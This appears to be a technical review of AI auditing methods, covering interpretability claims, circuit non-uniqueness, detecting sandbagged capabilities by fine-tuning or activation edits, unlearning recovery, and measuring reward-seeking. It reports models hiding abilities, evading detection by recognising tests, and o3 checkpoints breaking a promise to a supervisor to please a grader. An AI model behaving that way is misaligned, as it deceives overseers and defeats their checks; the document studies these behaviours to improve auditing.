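The counterfactual question is what change to h would have made the model refuse one prompt, x₀, on which a jailbreak succeeded. If the auditor finds such a change, Joshi and colleagues accept the claim that it would have caused a refusal in this run. They accept that it would do so for other prompts only if the auditor also has a causal model that covers them.

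### Probing, steering and removal in a toy network

Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. In a *rung mismatch*, the evidence comes from a lower rung than the claim, as when someone uses a probe's results to claim that a layer causes refusals. In an *identification gap*, the evidence comes from the right rung but fits several explanations, and the researcher asserts only one of them.

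An invented network with three activations, a, b and c, has both problems. On ordinary prompts, a and b are both 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if harmless, while c is always 0. The network refuses whenever a + c is above 0.5, and no later part of the network uses b.

| Activation | Does it predict refusal? | Effect of adding 1 on harmless prompts | Effect of setting it to 0 on harmful prompts |
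|---|---|---|---|
| a | Perfectly | The network refuses | The network complies |
| b | Perfectly | None | None |
| c | No | The network refuses | None |

A probe cannot distinguish a from b, so an auditor who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the network uses b to decide. Any edit to b would expose the mistake. Steering by addition cannot distinguish a from c. Adding 1 to c causes refusals, but c is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so it cannot explain why the network refuses some of them and not others. The auditor can distinguish a from c by setting each activation to 0, which is a different intervention but does not require a higher rung.

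Real steering has the same weakness. An experiment can show that P(R = 1 | do(h = h + αv)) changes with the steering strength α, but this doesn't establish what people usually want to claim, that the direction v corresponds to a variable the model itself uses to decide whether to refuse. Suppose later layers respond to h only through a weighted sum, w · h. Adding αv changes that sum by α(w · v), so adding any vector at right angles to w to v leaves the effect on refusal unchanged. In a layer with 4,096 activations, there are 4,095 independent vectors of this kind. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why many different directions can steer equally well.

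According to Joshi and colleagues, the stronger claim becomes more credible if v also works on new kinds of prompt, changes little besides refusal, and combines with the model's other computations as a causal account predicts.

### Sufficiency and necessity

When researchers edit a set of components S and the behaviour changes, they often call S the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that the change shows only that the edit is sufficient to shift the model's output on average. In their notation, the average of P(y | do(h_S = h*_S), x) over prompts x differs from the average of P(y | x). Even c in the toy network is sufficient by that standard.

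Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, propose stricter scores. Let M be the model's performance on the behaviour, here the share of harmful requests it refuses. The auditor replaces some activations with reference values, such as zero, and measures M again:

Sufficiency(S) = M with everything outside S replaced / M originally

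Necessity(S) = 1 − (M with S replaced / M originally)

In the toy network, a scores 1 on both measures and c scores 0 on both. Suppose that later layers also read b, so that the network refuses whenever a + b + c is above 0.5. Then a and b each have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because either can produce a refusal without the other. The refusals stop only when both are replaced. An auditor who replaced a alone would see no change and might conclude that a had no role.

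Trained models have this kind of redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup attention heads, which contribute more when researchers disable the heads that normally perform a task. So if an edit fails to remove a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the edited part was uninvolved.

Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns whether the answer to a particular prompt, x₀, would have been different without S. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues is an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If replacing S turns ten refusals into compliance and ten cases of compliance into refusals, the score is 0, even though replacing S changed twenty answers. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt avoids this problem.

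Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, which is an edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an edit lowers refusals by 60 percentage points and arithmetic accuracy by 20, its specificity is 60/80, or 0.75. The score depends on which control behaviours the auditor thinks to include.

### How often papers claim more than they test

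Joshi and colleagues measured how common such overstatement is in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggests. A linear probe counts as association, and an edit to activations as intervention. "Predicts" suggests association, "mediates" suggests intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" suggests a counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording above the method's rung, 76 by one rung and 23 by two.

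That percentage is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then repeated it. Their agreement about wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which fell short of the 0.6 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven models agreed on the wording of only about a third of the claims. The share they judged overstated ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and was 41.9% for Opus 4.5 with the fixed prompt. Shared training data could also inflate the models' agreement.

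The survey's result depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The survey treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an association. A paper that used the word to describe a probe's result would therefore be two rungs too high by the survey's rules but correct by the checklist's. "The circuit" may also just mean "the circuit we found". When the researchers stopped counting conventional phrases like these, the figure fell to 47%. They stress that the survey measures how readers could interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

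### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They studied networks small enough to check a very large number of possibilities. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the researchers wanted to know which method theirs used, and where.

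Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied an intermediate value from one run into another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this demanding causal test did not show which algorithm the network was using.

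As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable that does nothing always produces a different circuit, unless only the smallest circuit is accepted, and finding the smallest is generally intractable. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation. In the modified toy network, a and b are equally simple explanations of refusal, so simplicity is no reason to choose one over the other.

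Later studies suggest that larger networks have this problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same result. If the model's decision has some margin, the small difference does not change its answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took pre-trained language models from three families and tested every subset of each group of neurons that a typical study would report. It confirmed that more than one group can be sufficient. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This need not contradict the theorem, which covers circuits anywhere in the network, because the experiment looked only inside one reported group.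 The theorem might otherwise suggest more alternatives for confident answers, since they have larger margins. If the pattern holds for refusal, responses to borderline requests would be the hardest to trace to one set of neurons.

The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a case where two tasks with no overlap in language shared about 78% of their most important attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. An auditor who disabled a "refusal circuit" made of such heads might therefore disrupt many other behaviors.

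### Replaying a single answer

Some counterfactual questions about a language model are easy to answer because an auditor can rerun it on the same input with the same random choices. A counterfactual calculation has three steps: inferring the hidden factors, making the change and computing the result. The first is trivial here because the auditor already has the weights, the input and the random numbers.

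Suppose a model complies with a certain jailbreak in 60% of runs, and in 30% after an edit. From these rates, an auditor can tell only that the edit would have turned at least half of the complying runs into refusals, and possibly all of them. Suppose also that the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 in each run, and the model complies if the number is below its probability of complying. Then the edit changes only the runs whose number lies between 0.3 and 0.6, which is half of those that complied. If the auditor has recorded the numbers, replaying any run with the edit shows whether its answer would have changed.

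Work by Ravfogel and colleagues implies that the replay requires the original sampling software as well as the original seed. The auditor also has to specify where and when to make the edit, and should first check that replaying without an edit reproduces the original text.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that standard activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another, makes this change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps.

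This seems too strong for a precisely specified edit, because the network's own program is the causal model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network as a structural causal model whose variables are its activations. Joshi and colleagues leave some room for this view, since they list the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual as open. A reasonable answer is that patching gives one when the auditor specifies the edit completely and holds the input and random choices fixed.

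An auditor may know exactly what an edit does and still learn little about the mechanism. If the auditor replaces a layer's activations at every position with those from a refused prompt of the same length, the model's next-word probabilities will exactly match those for that prompt. So some edit that produces the start of a refusal almost always exists. The auditor learns about the mechanism from finding one only if the search is restricted, for example to small edits or to a direction chosen beforehand.

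### Counterfactuals about what a model wanted

Auditors of a model's goals want to ask a different sort of question, such as "Would the model have done this if it had not wanted G?" To answer it by editing activations, the auditor has to decide which activations represent wanting G, what values they would have if the model did not want it, and what else should stay the same. For example, if the model had already made a plan to achieve G, the auditor has to decide whether to keep the plan. The auditor might set the activations to zero, to their average, or to values from another prompt, and these choices may give different answers. Joshi and colleagues warn that the apparent effect of a variable can come partly from where a patch originates or how strongly the researcher applies it.

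In the original toy network, a and b both match "recognises harm" on every ordinary prompt, so either could be set to 0 to test whether the network would have refused a request if it had not recognised it as harmful. The network complies when a is set to 0 but still refuses when b is. Both calculations are exact, but they cannot both be right about the concept, so Joshi and colleagues' caution is justified for counterfactuals of this kind.

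If an auditor chooses a direction because it affects refusal, it is circular to then report that the concept of harm affects refusal. A better test would check whether editing the direction also changes other things that recognising harm should influence, such as how the model summarises the request. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends more varied and better-targeted interventions when several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. It adds that a high score for one explanation does not rule out an incompatible one.

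The auditor may not need a unique translation of "wanting G". Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study when all the causal models that fit a set of assumptions agree on every counterfactual. They show that these models can have different hidden variables, as long as the variables correspond in a suitable way. An auditor interested in one counterfactual only needs every plausible translation to give the same answer to that one. If the answers differ, the auditor should report the range.

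### Whether an auditor needs the mechanism

Some researchers think that interpretability does not need to identify unique mechanisms. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing test tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to their final goal, and judging methods by their performance on those tasks. By this standard, a direction is useful if adding it makes a model resist a good selection of jailbreaks, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to refuse. This avoids rewarding methods for internal measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations, which are poor evidence of what a model has learned.

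Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail later. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the type of data changed. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into simpler features. In the toy network, for example, a monitor that reads b predicts refusal perfectly on ordinary prompts. But if a jailbreak sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1, the network complies while the monitor still predicts a refusal.

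The two sides disagree less than they may appear to. A pragmatist can respond to the reply by adding harder tests, and Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of precision. Finding the group of dimensions that carries a concept may be enough to steer a model, while editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety measures, and a fuller understanding of mechanisms for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They acknowledge that results from the more ambitious approach still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

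The pragmatic approach works well for the claim that an edit reduces compliance with known types of jailbreak, because an auditor can check that claim with more tests. It works less well for the claim that a model has no hidden goal that would appear only outside tests, because the auditor may be unable to create the situation that would distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

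## Fine-tuning and weight changes as tests for hidden ability

Many safety claims concern what a model *cannot* do. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it failed tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. But the model may have the ability and still fail because of poor prompts or *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below its ability). An auditor who can change the weights can train the model briefly on the task and see whether it improves.

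*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

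Fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities and then fine-tuned them on correct answers. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. But the training examples can teach the model the ability the auditor is looking for.

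### An audit game with two teams

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify which models were hiding ability. A red team prepared five models for a practice round and five for the final. In each set, two models were sandbagging and three were benign. The red team verified the hidden ability by showing that each sandbagging model did at least 10 percentage points better on some task under a condition that only the red team knew. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

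A blue team then had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. It could compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be benign. In the final round, it had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. It received no feedback on its performance between the two stages. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%.

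| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one computer security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with training. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to improve its chances of winning, so the exact percentages mean little.

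Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected such a large model to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

In the practice round, reading transcripts exposed one of the two sandbagging models and led to no false accusations. In the final round, it revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar and made benign models look suspicious. Prompting was also misleading, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did when the blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses.

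Probes for deception did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also gave false alarms when Baobab and Oak used double negatives, a harmless habit of theirs, and they missed Oak's sandbagging. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Before it could train the models, it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

Fine-tuning on one demonstration was the most effective method. The blue team took a stronger model's solution to one problem, repeatedly trained the suspect model on it, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose most on the tasks where it had been hiding most. The team did not have time to try this on Oak's security task, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in security, and wrongly lowered its estimate. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one demonstration of the security task raised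 its accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. That helps a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model was sandbagging.

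Taylor and colleagues warn that the game gives no quantitative guarantees, because it had only ten models and one blue team. Fine-tuning worked on both sandbagging models in the final, but a method that fails on 77% of such models would succeed on both about 5% of the time. The two models were versions of the same Llama model, and models that sandbag because of their own goals may be harder to expose.

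### Predicting which prompts will succeed

Weight changes can also help an auditor estimate how a model will respond to attacks that nobody has tried. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They attacked each version with five methods that change the input and six that tamper with activations or weights.

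One of the best unlearning methods lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so an auditor who could only query the model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. Che and colleagues also tested a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of how much a prompt could bring out, but it does not set an upper limit, because the private attack did better on the other five versions.

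Tampering also improved predictions of how well the most successful input attack would work. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about 59% to 69%. This is a useful but moderate gain for an auditor who already has good input attacks.

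All 65 versions came from one original model, and 64 of them were snapshots from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tampering attacks and tests, which should make it easier to check the results on other models.

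### From the changed model back to the original

Fine-tuning replaces the original weights, θ, with new ones, θ′. The auditor then tests θ′, which is a different model, even if the change is small. To get from its performance to a conclusion about the original takes three steps:

1. The original model fails a task and the fine-tuned model succeeds, so the fine-tuned model has the ability.
2. The training could not have supplied the ability, so the original model had it too.
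3. Nothing else explains the original failure, such as a poor prompt or an unfamiliar answer format, so the original model was withholding the ability.

Some safety claims need only the first step. If a developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune them, the safety claim depends on what the fine-tuned model can do and how cheaply somebody can produce it. A claim that the original model was already capable needs the second step, and an accusation of sandbagging needs the third.

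The second step clearly fails on one of the game's tasks, tic-tac-toe. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstration. Training raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including those of benign models. Oak's security result is also ambiguous. Training raised its accuracy by about 35 points, but its accuracy was only 13 points higher under the red team's secret condition. The other 22 points or so may reflect new learning, or Oak may have performed below its best even when it was not sandbagging.

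### How to tell revealing from teaching

An auditor can look at how much training the improvement required. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. A model's loss on a question is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, so a pure guess among four options costs 2 bits. For n training examples, the excess description length is

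EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. EDL measures how much the model absorbed from the training data that also helps with new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, and training on 1,000 examples reduces both models' loss to 0.2 bits. The first model reaches that loss after one example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably already had the ability and the second probably had to learn it.

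Experiments support this distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a later task that used it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one.

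Bits are a better measure than the number of examples, because a long worked solution contains far more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The little information in each letter may explain why Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover most of the hidden performance on a multiple-choice test. EDL depends on the training method, so auditors should use the same one when comparing models. They should also score only the answer, because a model can improve quickly just by learning the expected format.

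Another approach is to train the model on data that cannot contain the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance that two unlearning methods had removed. In a more controlled test, described in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn independent facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. The year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any facts the model recovered must have survived in its weights.

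The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, for example, a model that recovered 88% of its accuracy would score about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score. This is still strong evidence that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. Facts that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning were harder to recover, so experiments with planted knowledge may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

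A reference model of known ability shows how much improvement to expect from training alone. Deeb and Roger note that the retraining should not help a model that never learned any of the facts, and they argue that relearning time means little without such a baseline. In the game, one programming demonstration raised the benign comparison model's score on the reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as a demonstration of those problems did. Without this comparison, the blue team might have taken a similar gain in another model as proof of sandbagging. The best reference would be a model of the same size and training that certainly lacks the ability, but an auditor will rarely have one.

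An auditor can also add random noise to the weights, which cannot teach the model the task because it contains no information about it. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game and kept the best score across several noise levels. On average, accuracy was 1.09 times its original value on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably, and choosing the best of several scores produces some improvement by chance.

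Auditors can also test for hidden ability by editing a model's activations, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set a model's activations along one direction to their average value in honest runs. Across eleven models, this closed 94 to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A single fixed value cannot contain the answers to many different questions, so the edit must reveal knowledge the model already had.

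In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), editing one layer restored performance in 28 of 33 runs across three types of sandbagging model. No single-layer edit worked on a fourth type, which needed a different technique. Both papers' methods also require examples of the model performing honestly, which a real auditor may not have. However, Le and colleagues found that a direction derived from grade-school science questions also restores hazardous knowledge, so the honest examples need not involve the dangerous subject.

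### When training does not help

If fine-tuning doesn't improve performance, the model may lack the ability or the training may have been inadequate. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less performance when the demonstrations were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate. This is a serious problem if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts but no demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that it can fail to bring out an ability that fine-tuning on correct examples then restores. Combining the two methods seems promising. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, the combination reliably restored performance even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. According to MATS, a research programme whose fellows worked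 on the study, neither method was reliable alone.

A failed attempt to bring out a hidden ability through fine-tuning is more informative if the auditor shows that the same procedure works on a similar model with a known hidden ability. Even then, the auditor can conclude only that the model still could not do the task after a certain amount and kind of training.

### Why goals are harder to test this way

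These tests work because teaching a model a difficult ability usually takes a lot of information. But changing a model's tendencies can take very little. Che and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples overcame GPT-3.5's safeguards. Any capable language model can already write a lie. If ten examples make it lie regularly, the auditor cannot tell whether they revealed an existing tendency to deceive or created a new one. This result is good evidence that the model already had the ability to lie, but poor evidence that it had a goal of deceiving people.

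Restoring a model's performance does not reveal why it was low. In *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, training restored the performance of models that had been instructed to sandbag. It worked because it made the models worse at following those instructions in general, not because it made them averse to sandbagging. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this for a change in the models' aims.

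A goal might also survive the training. Taylor and colleagues note that a model could perform well when it suspects it is being trained and keep sandbagging elsewhere. MATS reports that the combined method depends on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. Model B, for example, complies only when it recognises a test. If an auditor trains it to comply using tests it recognises, there is almost nothing to correct because it already complies on them.

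Weight changes can still provide clues about goals. Suppose fine-tuning on one demonstration greatly improves a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but not on equally difficult harmless tests, and a reference model shows no such difference. The original model was then probably underperforming selectively, and the auditor should investigate why. But in all these sandbagging experiments, researchers deliberately trained or instructed the models to underperform, so the results provide little evidence about models that might develop such a goal by themselves. Blind audits of planted goals and repeated training runs provide more direct evidence.

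### Fine-tuning through an interface and holding the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. The customer uploads examples and can then query the fine-tuned model, but the weights stay on the company's servers. This access is enough for some of the tests above.

| Test | Through an interface | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a few demonstrations or unrelated data | Yes, if the company accepts the data | Yes |
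| Give a reference model the same training | Only if the interface offers a suitable model | Yes, with the reference model's weights |
| Calculate EDL | Only if the company reports the necessary losses | Yes |
| Test versions saved during training | Only if the company provides them | Yes |
| Add noise or remove weights | No | Yes |
| Read or edit activations | No | Yes |

Training on one demonstration, the most effective method in the sandbagging game, therefore does not require access to the weights. An interface that also provided saved versions of the model would let an auditor repeat the blue team's procedure almost exactly. The main obstacle may be the company's safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous training data could reject the demonstrations an auditor needs to test for a dangerous ability, so the company would have to exempt auditors from the filter.

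Companies can also give auditors a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting such a model and fine-tuning for a specific ability as the two common ways to bring out what a model can do. Auditors need only query access to use a helpful-only model, but it cannot replace fine-tuning if they suspect sandbagging. In the game, the sandbagging models did not improve when the blue team trained them not to refuse.

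An auditor who fine-tunes through an interface also has to trust that the company fine-tuned the model it plans to release, with the data and settings the auditor chose. An auditor who holds the weights can do the fine-tuning without relying on the company, but still needs evidence that the company will deploy those same weights. With de facto white-box access, the company runs the auditor's code but keeps the weights. This allows every test in the table, but the auditor again has to trust that the code ran on the right model.

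## Retraining and training records as evidence of where a goal came from

An auditor may want to establish that a certain part of training gave a model its goal, or that the model pursues the goal for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently, and this definition bears on both claims. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

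### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from D to X and another from X to U.

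Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of X, U and D, which describes how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for X is p, the mechanism for U is q, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change, and draws an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule if the rule changes.

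A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. Lowering p to 0.25 instead has the same effect, because the mouse then usually slides the wrong way. Arrows therefore run from both p and q to the decision rule.

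These arrows do not yet show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in a particular square. To find out, the experimenter makes cheese equally likely in both squares and varies p again. If the mouse no longer responds, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter also makes the mouse's position independent of its choice and varies q. A mouse that was adapting to get cheese should now stop, since its choice no longer affects whether it gets any. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the supposed goal, and disappears when the decision has no effects. Only the arrow from q is terminal here, so the cheese is the goal.

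The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse wants cheese only to feed its young, and the graph leaves out the young, the procedure will still label the cheese as the goal. An auditor can therefore establish that a model pursues G for its own sake only relative to the other aims the auditor tested. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right graph, but they assume that the agent adopts the best decision rule after each change and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism freely.

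### Why the test usually involves training

A person who hears that the cheese has moved can adapt, but most systems trained by reinforcement learning cannot, because their weights stop changing when training ends. Kenton and colleagues compare these systems to a thermostat, which keeps switching the heater on even if somebody has rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, a trained network generally counts as an agent only together with its training. To see how the network's decision rule depends on q, an experimenter has to retrain it with the cheese somewhere else.

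The goal an auditor finds by retraining a model may belong to the training process and not to the finished network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. If the designers had trained it with coins in varied places, it would probably have learned to go to the coin, so the training process adapts to the coin's position. But the network they produced runs right wherever the coin is.

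Language models are closer to the person than to the thermostat, since they can respond to new information in a prompt. An auditor could tell a model that its actions now have different consequences and watch what it does. But the model may not believe the prompt, or may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they told models that a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, would reward something different from what the user wanted. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

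### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so their behaviour again fits more than one goal. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training.

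The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented news articles, memos and papers that treat some false claim as fact. In their first attempts, the documents described the preference of only one party. Models then tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour did not show whom they were trying to please. The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and that the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

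Grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

A positive gap means the model's choices favour the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate any behaviour they described.

The researchers mainly studied four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

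A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

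Training on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because all the documents discuss honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

A network's weights do not change by themselves, so if the measurement is sound, something in the training between the early and late checkpoints increased the model's reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the result. For example, if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, the gaps between the other parties should have widened too. The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible, and it covers only one run.

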